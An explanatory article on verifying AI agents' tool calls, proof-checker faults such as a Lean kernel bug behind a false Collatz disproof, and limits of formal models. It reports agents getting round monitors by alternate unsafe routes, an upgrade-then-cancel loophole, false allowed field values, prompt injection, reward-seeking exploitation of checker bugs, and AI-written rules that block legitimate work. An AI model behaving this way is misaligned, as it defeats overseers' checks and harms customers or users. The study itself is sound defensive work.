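In one example, the plan looks up a booking, calculates its age, and cancels it if the customer made it within the last 24 hours. Dafny rejects this plan because no path checks whether a flight has already flown. The model receives the error and can retry up to eight times.

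Checking a plan in advance is useful because the agent has not yet done anything irreversible. It also covers later obligations, such as reading a file back after writing it. Short plans are easier to verify, so Soteria supplies verified procedures for common jobs like cancellation. With these, 65 of 68 airline plans by GPT-5.4-mini passed, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

However, Soteria's plans can't contain loops, and the proof covers only an agent that follows the plan, which language models don't always do. In one airline test, GPT-5.4-mini still committed 12 violations when it had verified plans and ready-made procedures. The violations stopped only when He and colleagues added a monitor that checked each call.

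### Checking each call as it happens

A monitor of this kind adds the proposed call to the trace and blocks the call if the extended trace would break a rule. It plays the same role as the shield on the hospital cart, and it works even if the agent plans as it goes.

AgentSpec is a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, conditions and a response, such as blocking the call or logging it. Dantas and colleagues report that it prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by embodied agents, and that checking a rule took milliseconds. AgentSpec did much worse when He and colleagues translated their airline rules into its format. Agents still committed 7 to 21 violations over 50 tasks, depending on the model. He and colleagues were testing a rival system and did the translation themselves, so the comparison isn't neutral, but the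 earlier results clearly don't carry over to every setting.

*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) instead compiles the policy into constraints for an SMT solver. A solver is most useful when some values are still unknown, as in the search for the two refunds. Once the agent has proposed a specific call, a program can usually just evaluate the rules, as Soteria's monitor does to save time.

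Amazon's Cedar is a language for access rules. A Cedar policy permits or forbids a request based on who is making it, what action they want to take, what the action applies to, and the context. A request succeeds only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. Adding a "forbid" rule therefore can never let more requests through, so a company can add one in an emergency without rereading the rest. Yu and colleagues cite work that translates agents' instructions into Cedar policies and checks them with a theorem prover. But Cedar evaluates each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones, so to enforce the refund invariant, the shop's software would have to supply R with every request.

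All these systems still need someone to turn the written policy into rules, and AI-written rules can block legitimate work. In Yu and colleagues' tests, a language model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the login tools. Simple checks against the tools' schemas repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate airline rules and 13% of the retail ones.

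With the corrected rules, the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. These are a company's own figures in a preprint. In a simulated bank, however, one of the rules blocked payment of a genuine bill. It allowed payments only to people the user had named or paid before, and the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill.

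Even when checking code is proved to match its specification, the specification may mistranslate the policy. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a formal specification from the policy, then writes a checker in Lean with a proof that the checker matches the specification. If the model misreads the policy, the specification and the checker may both contain the same error, which the proof would not reveal.

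### Checking the trace afterwards

An "eventually" rule such as G(search → F cite), which requires a citation at some point after every search, can't fail while the agent is still working, so Elkoussy and Perez check such rules only when the task is over. They then score the trace as 1 minus the broken rules' share of the total rule weight. *PROBE* (2026) checks 20 policies against the full record, which includes the conversation, the tool calls and the state of the environment.

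A check run after an agent has acted can't undo a refund, but it can show that the agent reached a correct answer by an unreliable method. Elkoussy and Perez asked models to find functions and classes in public code repositories, then checked whether every name and number in the answer had appeared in a tool's output. Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly about half the time, but none of its correct answers passed this check. It was probably answering from memory, which will fail when the code changes.

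Telling the models to answer only from what they had found made more answers pass, but mostly because the models refused to answer. A refusal contains no names to check, so it satisfies the rule vacuously.

| When | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the plan runs | Covers future steps, and nothing irreversible has happened | Needs a complete plan that the agent will follow |
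| At each call | Can stop a bad call from any agent | Can't tell whether the agent will do what it must do later |
| After the task | Has the whole record | Too late to prevent harm |

A shop that handles refunds should use at least the per-call check, because only that check still works when the agent departs from its plan. Checking the plan as well gives the agent a better chance of finishing the job.

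### What the tests found

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks: 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and computing jobs. They found no violations with any model. Soteria's monitor blocks calls using the same rules that He and colleagues used to count violations, which makes this result less impressive. They also corrected some of the rules and added others while auditing the results.

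Whether agents still completed their tasks is more informative. With Claude Opus 4.6, the shares of tasks completed without a violation were as follows.

| Benchmark | No checks | AgentSpec | Soteria | Cost per task, no checks | Cost per task, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 | $0.80 |
| Retail | 46.5% | 37.7% | 90.4% | $0.37 | $0.64 |
| Toolathlon | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% | $0.97 | $0.43 |

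Much of the improvement in retail came from tasks where the unaided model gathered all the information it needed but then passed the customer to a human. A verified plan specified which change the model should make and when. The extra cost in the two customer-service benchmarks comes from Soteria writing a new plan each time the customer replies.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. In five repeated runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference within the margin of error. On Toolathlon, Opus with no checks completed 30.2% of tasks when violations were ignored, so enforcing the rules prevented some useful work as well as some violations.

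Elkoussy and Perez tested AgentLTL on artificial tasks that required models to follow a set procedure using simple arithmetic tools. In one setting, the monitor blocked a bad call with a warning but let it through if the agent repeated it. This raised compliance scores for five of seven models, in one case from 0.79 to 0.96, and lowered them slightly for the other two. In a stricter setting, the monitor ended the task after three violations of the same rule. Three models then scored lower than with no enforcement, because they had no chance to recover.

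The score can also serve as a reward in training. Elkoussy and Perez trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a reward that was half compliance, a quarter correctness and a quarter similarity to a reference solution. On the full set of tasks, its share of correct answers rose from 13% to 57%, and its average number of tool calls fell from about 50 to 9. It isn't clear whether this would work for larger models or messier tools.

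### Does blocking unsafe actions make agents safe?

The survey by Dantas and colleagues includes a study of household agents in which a system called ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% while the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks. ProbGuard uses past runs to estimate how likely the current course of action is to end in a violation, so that it can intervene early.

The other study tested two fairly small open-weight models on τ-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service transactions. Its monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. Yet in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes when the monitor blocked the first one. Dantas and colleagues call this effect the "verifier tax".

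They rate the evidence for both systems as Very Low, their lowest grade, which means the true figures probably differ substantially from the reported ones. The 5% figure comes from a single unreplicated study of one kind of task and has no confidence interval.

Newer results suggest this isn't a general rule. In He and colleagues' airline tests, agents under three ordinary monitors completed 22% to 56% of tasks without a violation, depending on the model and the monitor. Yu and colleagues' rules improved the airline agent's success rate in most of their comparisons, and their agent, too, was a fairly small open-weight model.

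The system's response after blocking a call seems to matter a lot. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which makes the model produce a permitted call in place of the forbidden one. With GPT-5, it raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. Elkoussy and Perez point out that stopping outright can itself do harm, because it may leave a transaction half finished. For example, if a monitor halts an agent after it has cancelled a flight but before it has issued the refund, the customer has neither the flight nor the money.

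### Calls that pass every rule

A policy can allow a tool call that doesn't serve the user's purpose. Yu and colleagues tested their banking agent against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. The agent never paid the attacker, but in 8 of 288 cases it sent the money to someone else the user had paid before, which the policy allows.

An airline agent in He and colleagues' tests got around the rules in a different way, by upgrading a booking to business class and then cancelling it. The policy allows customers to cancel business-class bookings. Soteria would have caught the agent's failure to check whether any of the flights had already been flown. But the printed eligibility rule requires only that an earlier lookup showed business class, so an agent could satisfy it by looking up the booking again after the upgrade.

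A field can also hold an allowed value that is false. In the retail rules, the reason for a cancellation must be "no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake". If a customer cancels because the shop was rude, the agent can enter "ordered by mistake" and every check will pass, because the monitor can only compare the reason with the list of allowed values.

An agent can also spread harm over several systems. Suppose the shop's payment system refunds 60 to the customer's card, and a separate loyalty system issues 60 in store credit for the same order. Each system keeps its own running total below 100, so both invariants hold, and the customer again has 120. Preventing this requires a single total that covers both systems, which may belong to different departments or companies.

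Finally, the proofs no longer hold if a tool doesn't meet its contract. Suppose the refund tool pays 60 but the connection drops before it replies. The agent gets an error, R stays at 0, and a second attempt pays another 60. In its strictest mode, Soteria lets the model retry after this kind of error, which is sensible for a lookup but dangerous for a payment. A common remedy is to give each refund a unique number and have the tool pay only once per number.

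Soteria checks every result against the tool's postcondition and stops the task if the check fails, because a broken contract invalidates the proof of the plan. But by then the tool has already acted. And if the postcondition requires only a valid confirmation number, a faulty tool that returns one without sending any money still passes.

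## Checking the proof checker and the software a proof relies on

The shop's proof about refunds also depends on software that has nothing to do with refunds. Suppose an engineer writes the refund monitor in Lean and proves that the total refunded on an order never exceeds the price. A bug in Lean's proof checker could let it accept a proof of a false theorem. Even if the theorem is true, a bug in the compiler or the operating system could still let a customer be refunded more than the price.

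### Listing the trusted base

An engineer can list the trusted base by working from the theorem to the running machine and writing down each part that nobody has proved correct. For the refund monitor, where R is the amount refunded so far and P is the price, the list might look like this.

| Part | What the proof takes for granted | What a fault could do |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | It accepts only valid proofs | Lean accepts a proof of R ≤ P for code that lets R exceed P |
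| Added axioms | They are true and don't contradict each other | One contradiction makes every statement provable |
| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code says | The compiled program leaves out the check |
| Runtime and operating system | Memory, files and the network behave as described | A power cut erases R after the system has reported saving it |
| Unproved libraries | Each one meets its contract | The library that reads messages turns 60 into 6 |
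| Formal model of the processor | The real chip behaves like the model | An instruction gives a different result on the chip |

The specification belongs on the list too. The last row applies only when the proof is about machine code, as in Anthropic and Theorem's proofs about a modelled RISC-V machine.

Axioms, which the checker accepts without proof, can contain mistakes. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) gives an example from Rocq. Suppose a programmer wants an axiom declaring a natural number below 10 but types 0 instead of 10. No natural number is below 0, so the axiom is contradictory and Rocq will accept a proof of any statement, as with a contradictory precondition.

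An axiom can also be consistent and still misdescribe the program. Developers usually run a Rocq program by translating it into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, and they may use an axiom to describe a function written directly in OCaml. If the axiom is that the function returns at least 3, but the OCaml code returns 0, Rocq can prove that a test for a result of at least 3 always succeeds, even though the test fails when the program runs.

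### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which all have machine-checked proofs, and found 16. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers and has to keep them consistent when machines crash or messages go missing.

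| Place | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build program reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Shim layer, the unproved code that connects the proved code to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
| Protocols, the proved rules for keeping the servers consistent | 0 | |

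(The paper's text mentions four bugs in verification tools, but its list has three.)

Most of the shim bugs came from false assumptions about the network, the disk or memory. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages, so a duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one. Another bug crashed code that Rocq had generated from a verified function. The function listed the requests that a server had missed, and it ran out of stack memory when there were more than 500,000 of them. The proof didn't account for memory limits.

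The worst tool bug combined two faults. IronFleet's package included a 64-bit copy of the solver Z3 with 32-bit libraries, so Z3 couldn't start. The build program searched the verifier's output for a count of errors, found none, and stopped reading before it reached the crash message, so it reported every program as verified, even one that asserted "false". A developer could have found this in a minute by running the tool on a false statement, but people rarely do that when a tool seems to be working.

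IronFleet's developers disputed one of the specification bugs. Fonseca and colleagues had changed seven lines of code so that the servers no longer ignored duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about this and that their definition of correctness didn't cover duplicate requests. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is impressive, because these protocols are notoriously hard to implement. The researchers counted 12 protocol bugs in a sample of one year's bug reports for four unverified systems. This isn't a fair comparison, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Among the three verified systems, though, IronFleet had the fewest unproved components and no shim bugs. But three research prototypes are a small sample, and the search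 concentrated on their source code and specifications, so it may have missed bugs in other parts of the trusted base.

### Where CompCert's bugs were

Monniaux and Boulmé found much the same pattern in CompCert, the C compiler with a machine-checked proof. They reviewed its trusted base and the known bugs in the official version and two variants. None of the bugs were in the verified parts. Two were in the code that interprets the C source, and most were in the code that expands and prints assembly instructions.

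CompCert's proof ends at a data structure that represents the instructions. Unproved OCaml code then writes them out as text, which an assembler turns into machine code. In a variant for the KVX processor, this code printed the instruction "nand" as "and", which gives the opposite result for every pair of bits. The assembler accepted it because "and" is a valid instruction. The compiler rarely uses "nand", so the bug went unnoticed until the developers compiled randomly generated programs.

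The same variant had a mistake in its model of the processor. The KVX has a special load instruction that returns 0 for an invalid memory address instead of stopping the program. The model treated every address outside the program's own blocks of memory as invalid, but the chip checks only whole pages of memory. A load from just past the end of a block could therefore return whatever was stored there on the real chip, while the model gave 0.

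Some faults would have caused harm only if someone had changed the compiler. CompCert's specification lists which registers (the processor's own storage slots) each instruction overwrites, but for several processors it omitted some. The compiler kept nothing important in the omitted registers, so its output was correct. If a developer had added a common optimisation for two of those processors, the compiler would have produced wrong code and every proof would still have passed.

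Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs caused by axioms or by the translation into OCaml, although academics give these a lot of attention. The bugs were in the printing code, so they recommend testing that systematically instead, even though the work is less interesting.

### The lean-zip dispute

In 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used zlib compression library, along with proofs about it. One of the main theorems is that, for any data smaller than a gigabyte, decompressing the output of the compression function returns the original data.

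kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author had a Claude agent attack the program. The author first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up early on code it knew to be verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, which made 105,823,818 runs in total. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two faults elsewhere.

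One was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. It read a file's size from the archive's header and requested that much memory without comparing it with the size of the archive. A tiny archive whose header gave a size of several exabytes would crash the program. Nobody had written a specification for this part, so there was no proof that could have exposed the bug.

The other was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. To store n bytes, the runtime requested 24 + n bytes, using 64-bit arithmetic. When n was 2^64 − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and the program could then write past the end of them. This is the same kind of overflow as in the binary-search midpoint, and it affected every version of Lean up to that time.

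Some programmers objected to the post's title. They argued that the theorem was still true, and that a bug in unverified code no more undermined the proof than a bug in the operating system would. Others replied that users run the whole program, and that someone whose money is stolen is no better off because the fault was in the runtime.

The objectors are right about the proof, since developers can fix both faults without changing the theorem. But the post summarises lean-zip's announcement as a claim of "end to end" correctness, which most people would expect to include opening a ZIP file. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip compressed, whereas an attacker would supply a file from somewhere else. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy the theorem too, although lean-zip has other proofs about the compression format.

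### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The tool bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were all outside the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs. In 2026, people found several bugs in that part too.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a fault in Lean's kernel. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July. To exploit it, an attacker had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, where such a program could already cheat in simpler ways. The fault didn't affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs whose authors may be dishonest.

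A more serious fault came to light three days later. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by 1 when odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Mathematicians have been trying to prove the conjecture for nearly a century. Lean accepted Kumar's proof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

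skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the Lean developers' account of what went wrong. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of "False", which no sound checker should accept, and reported it. The developers produced a repair within an hour and released it the same day.

Lean's kernel failed to check the types of certain arguments in some nested data type definitions. The front end does check them, so an ordinary proof would have produced an error, but a program could bypass the front end by sending a definition directly to the kernel. The mistake was in the kernel's code, not in the logic Lean is based on.

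nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel had missed, but it had an unrelated fault of its own, which Bailey's project had fixed about a week before the report on Lean. The false proof exploited both. Kumar believes that the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the repair to Lean, suggested that the faults surfaced together because AI models had become good enough to find them.

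Unlike the fault from earlier that week, this one could also get past comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). A later test release from August, described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc2* (2026), has a stricter kernel that rejects a class of irregular data type definitions that could previously escape its checks.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found similar bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year for Rocq. In March 2026 alone, people using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven faults in Rocq's kernel.

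Monniaux and Boulmé considered it highly unlikely that a bug in the proof checker's kernel would mislead CompCert's developers. The developers would have to trigger the bug by accident, without anyone noticing, and so "prove" an optimisation correct when it fails only in cases too rare for testing to find. This is a good argument about people who are trying to prove true theorems, but it is much weaker for an AI system whose training rewards any proof that the checker accepts, because a false proof that exploits a bug earns the same reward as a real one.

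### Defences against a faulty checker

Proof assistants reduce the risk by keeping the kernel small. Rocq Prover's *Introduction and Contents* explains that users build proofs with tactics, some of which are complicated automatic procedures. If a bug in a tactic produces an invalid proof, the kernel should reject it. But developers also add features to kernels for speed. Rocq's kernel has two fast evaluators, and Monniaux and Boulmé mention several critical bugs in them. One, since fixed, let users prove "False" with a data type that had more than 255 cases.

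Researchers can also try to prove the checker correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a Lean checker written in Lean, with proofs about parts of it, and this work exposed one soundness bug. But Lean4Lean also had the kernel fault from the Collatz disproof, because its developers had ported the faulty code from the official kernel.

The main difficulty with using several checkers is that they may share faults. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one in 1,000 false proofs. Both will accept about one false proof in a million if their faults are unrelated, but one in 1,000 if one checker is a copy of the other. The checker in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* started as a copy of nanoda, so agreement between the two provides little extra assurance. Sonanoda rejected all 49 bad proofs in the Arena's shared tests, but those tests cover only faults that somebody thought to include.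 Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a Rust kernel written from scratch, which is more useful as a second checker.

The figure of one in a million also assumes that false proofs arrive at random. Someone looking for a false proof can find a fault in each checker and combine them, as happened with the Collatz disproof. A second checker still makes this harder, because the attacker needs two faults instead of one. The Lean Language Reference says in its notes on version 4.33.0 that some kernel faults fixed in that release could get past comparator unless users also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

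One command in Lean lists the axioms behind a theorem, and the list can reveal a different kind of problem. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function for cutting up text that gave one result by its logical definition and another when compiled. The researchers used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel wasn't at fault, because the proof used an optional feature that accepts a compiled program's answer as a proof step, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. Lean's list of axioms showed this, because it contained one entry besides the three standard ones.

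A project can automatically check which axioms its proofs depend on. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* does this for all 56 of its declarations, so a test fails if an edit makes one of them depend on a new axiom. But the test covers only assumptions that someone declared, so it can't detect a kernel that skips a check.

For everything outside the checker, the main defence is ordinary testing. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit, PK, that duplicates network messages, interrupts disk writes and simulates operating system errors while the program runs. It also gives the verifier tasks that ought to fail. PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It misses the stack overflow, for example, because none of its tests measure how much memory the verified code uses. PK was built after the 16 bugs were found, so it would probably do less well on new ones.

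### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College who leads a project to formalise mathematics in Lean, has suggested four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have verified in Lean. Xataka reports them from his blog:

- Is the statement the right one?
- Does the proof compile?
- Does it prove exactly that statement?
- Does it exploit a fault in Lean?

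A person has to answer the question about the statement. This is easier if the statement uses definitions from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, instead of the proof author's own. Anyone with enough computing power can compile the proof, and comparator can check that it proves the intended statement. To answer the last question, people can run several checkers and look at the list of axioms. The Collatz disproof failed only on this last question, and in July 2026 a careful person could have run two checkers and still got the wrong answer.

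For software, the engineer should also ask which code will run that the theorem doesn't cover. Even if lean-zip's theorem about compression passed all four of Buzzard's questions, the program would still crash on a bad archive.

A proof that every checker accepted in June 2026 might rely on a fault that nobody discovered until July. Anyone who depends on a proof should therefore keep its files and rerun them when new versions of the checkers come out.

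## Stating and testing assumptions about the world

Rerunning a proof on a better checker can expose a fault in the old checker, but it can't show whether the proof's assumptions hold outside the computer. A well-known failure of such an assumption happened at a military radar station in 1960.

### The moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated that many Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat didn't believe it, partly because the system was new and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in New York. The moon had risen, and the station was picking up radar signals reflected from it, a possibility the designers hadn't considered.

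Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) uses this case to explain what a proof of correctness leaves out. Programmers write both the program and its specification in terms of a model, such as one in which strong echoes from beyond the horizon come from missiles. Logicians have a precise theory of how a program relates to its model, but according to Smith, nobody had a theory of how the model relates to the world. A proof can therefore show only that two formal descriptions agree, so proving the Thule program correct would not have stopped the moon from setting off the alarm. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this agreement "relative consistency" instead of correctness.

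Every model leaves things out, because a complete one would be too complicated to use. Smith mentions traffic lights that detect waiting vehicles by their metal and so tend to miss bicycles. He also once saw a tractor caught halfway across a junction when the lights changed, because it was slower than the system allowed for. Listing all the assumptions is hard. A specification for a refrigerator might require an inside temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, but a customer could unplug the refrigerator or run a toaster inside it. The specification doesn't mention toasters, but no sensible person would blame the manufacturer for the resulting temperature.

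Simulation doesn't solve the problem, because a simulator is built from a model too. A simulator that left out the moon would not have revealed the fault at Thule, however many nights it simulated. Smith concludes that only experience with the real system tests the model, which is a serious difficulty for a missile defence system that everybody hopes never to use.

Nancy Leveson, who has worked on software accidents as an expert witness, goes further, writing in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. This is her expert judgement rather than a count, but the moon and tractor cases both fit it.

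Smith acknowledges that trying to prove a program correct forces engineers to write their model down, and this probably matters more than he suggests. An astronomer could have quickly rejected the claim "Every strong echo from beyond the horizon is a missile", but only if someone had shown it to them.

### Fetzer's argument and the replies

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer made the stronger claim that program verification, as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance, was "not even a theoretical possibility". He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that a program causes a physical machine to behave in some way, and only experience can show how a physical machine will behave.

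Ten researchers replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and accused him of attacking a position that nobody held, since the field had never promised an absolute guarantee.

Fetzer pointed to a promise by C.A.R. Hoare, who had written that, in principle, pure deduction from a program's text can reveal all the consequences of running it. The logician Jon Barwise repeated the quotation in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, and a mathematician pointed out that it omitted the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that the missing words don't settle the matter. An "environment" can be a computer's physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them, and Hoare's claim is reasonable only in the second sense.

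The letter's complaint also looks weaker beside what other defenders of verification were writing. John McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, rejected Fetzer's conclusion but said the field's goal was to eliminate the need to test programs on cases. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, says that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification lets people abandon testing altogether. McCarthy came fairly close to that view, although he also listed ways a verified program can fail, including a broken machine and a specification that doesn't describe what the customer wanted.

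McCarthy distinguished two kinds of specification for a program that acts on the world. For a program that directs aircraft landing at an airport, one specification concerns only the program's inputs and outputs, for example that it never clears an aircraft to land until the previous one has left the runway. An engineer can prove this from the program's text and the rules of the programming language. The other specification is that the aircraft land safely. Proving this requires assuming that the sensors locate the aircraft correctly, the radio works, the pilots obey, and no aircraft is flying outside the system. Once these assumptions are stated, an engineer can try to prove that the first specification implies the second, and the airport can check whether the assumptions hold.

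Other replies treated verification as applied mathematics. Barwise reports that Bevier, Smith and Young argued that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference hardly matters, and that anyone who denies this would have to give up physics too. Barwise agrees about computers but is much less confident about their surroundings. He thinks modelling a computer, or even the solar system, is easy compared with modelling the beliefs and habits of the person using the program. This seems to be the best answer to Fetzer, whose argument applies equally to chips and pilots even though engineers have excellent models of chips and poor models of pilots.

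Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a much shorter refutation. If a specification is logically equivalent to "true", a one-step proof shows that any program meets it, even one running on real hardware. This refutes the literal claim that verification is impossible, but such a specification places no requirements on the program. Proving anything informative about a physical machine requires an assumption about how the machine behaves.

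By 1990, the two sides held similar views. In *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (1990), Fetzer wrote that proofs provide relative, inconclusive evidence about a program's performance and should be one method among several. Charlie Martin, who had been arguing with him online, found almost nothing to disagree with. Another participant, Ralph Johnson, noted that testing doesn't give an absolute guarantee either.

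Testing is particularly weak for software. Paulson compares a computer system to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. He also asked Gerwin Klein what people still test in seL4, the operating system core with a full proof. They test the code that the proof assumes is correct, unverified configurations, and the system's speed. They also test verified code to check whether its functions do what their designers intended.

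### A car on a wet road

A simple braking controller shows how a correct proof and a crash can coexist. A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The controller applies the brakes fully when the obstacle is 40 metres away, and the brakes take effect at once. A car that slows at a constant rate a from speed v stops after a distance of v²/(2a). The engineer assumes that a is at least 6 m/s², which gives

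v²/(2a) ≤ 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 metres

The car therefore stops with at least 6.7 metres to spare. The theorem is "if a ≥ 6, the car stops before the obstacle". Now it rains, and the tyres can slow the car at only 3 m/s².

| Road | Deceleration | Distance needed | Result when braking starts at 40 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 6 m/s² | 33.3 metres | Stops 6.7 metres short |
| Wet | 3 m/s² | 66.7 metres | Hits the obstacle |

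The speed at the obstacle is the square root of 20² − 2 × 3 × 40, about 12.6 m/s, or 46 km/h. The theorem is still true, because it applies only when a is at least 6, and a proof checker would still accept its proof.

*A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) distinguishes preconditions from guards, which are tests built into the program itself. In these terms, the condition a ≥ 6 is a precondition. A driver can't guarantee the road's grip, so a guard looks like the better choice.

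The engineer could instead assume only that a ≥ 3. The controller would then have to start braking at 66.7 metres, or the car would have to approach at no more than 15.5 m/s. This covers the wet road but makes driving on dry roads slower. It doesn't cover ice, where the car decelerates at 1 m/s² and needs 200 metres to stop. A controller that always allowed for ice would make everyday driving too slow for most passengers to accept. Someone has to decide which roads the theorem should cover, based on measurements of roads.

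### Checking the model while the car drives

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method of the same name for building such guards automatically. The method derives a monitor from the verified model, along with a proof that the monitor checks the right conditions.

The monitor takes readings at intervals and determines whether the model allows the change from one reading to the next. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) describes this as asking whether the model can explain the observed behaviour. The verified model is too slow to run directly, because it contains differential equations and leaves some choices open. ModelPlex turns it into a condition on numbers that a small computer can evaluate quickly. For the braking car, with readings 0.1 seconds apart, the condition is

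v_new ≤ v_old − 0.6

since a car that slows by at least 6 m/s² loses at least 0.6 m/s in that time. (The last reading, when the car stops, needs a separate case.)

Like the hospital cart's shield, the ModelPlex monitor in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) sits between the controller and the motors or brakes and can switch to a safe fallback. Older systems of this kind checked only the controller's decisions, while ModelPlex also checks whether the physical surroundings behave as the model requires. The same work derives monitors from a textbook model of a bouncing ball, and a real ball violates them. A monitor derived from a model that is too exact will sound the alarm all the time, so "slows by at least 6" is a better assumption than "slows by exactly 6".

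On the wet road, the car slows from 20 to 19.7 m/s in the first 0.1 seconds, and the monitor correctly reports a violation. By then the car has travelled about 2 metres. It is 38 metres from the obstacle and needs 64.7 metres to stop. Although the monitor detected the false assumption almost as early as possible, the only fallback that can still prevent a crash is steering around the obstacle, if there is room.

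*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) states that the monitor detects a violation from its physical effects as early as possible, and that the system could recover if the fallback acted when the violation started. In the car example, the violation has no physical effect until the car brakes, because wet and dry roads produce the same readings while it is cruising. To stop in time, the car would have to detect the problem at least 66.7 metres away, which is 1.3 seconds before the controller starts braking.

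Sensor error adds to the delay. If each speed reading can be off by 0.2 m/s, the difference between two readings can be off by 0.4 m/s. To avoid false alarms, the monitor has to accept any measured speed loss of at least 6t − 0.4 m/s after t seconds. The wet car loses 3t m/s, but the measured loss could be as high as 3t + 0.4 m/s. The monitor is guaranteed to detect the problem only once 3t + 0.4 is less than 6t − 0.4, which takes about 0.27 seconds. The car travels more than 5 metres in that time.

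One remedy is to test the assumption before the car has to rely on it. If the car brakes hard for 0.1 seconds when it is 80 metres away, it detects the wet road with 78 metres left, which is enough to stop. Gentle braking wouldn't reveal the difference, because it works on both wet and dry roads. But the test covers only the stretch of road where the car brakes. If the first 10 metres of the braking zone are dry and the other 30 are wet, the monitor detects no problem at first, and the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. A car can also use indirect evidence, such as a rain sensor or warnings from cars ahead. This evidence is available before the car brakes, but using it requires a further assumption about how rain affects grip.

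A late alarm still has some value, since the car can warn the vehicles behind it and the manufacturer can stop relying on the theorem in wet weather. Assumptions about computer networks fail too. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured tests that were assumed to be isolated.

### The proposal to guarantee AI safety by proof

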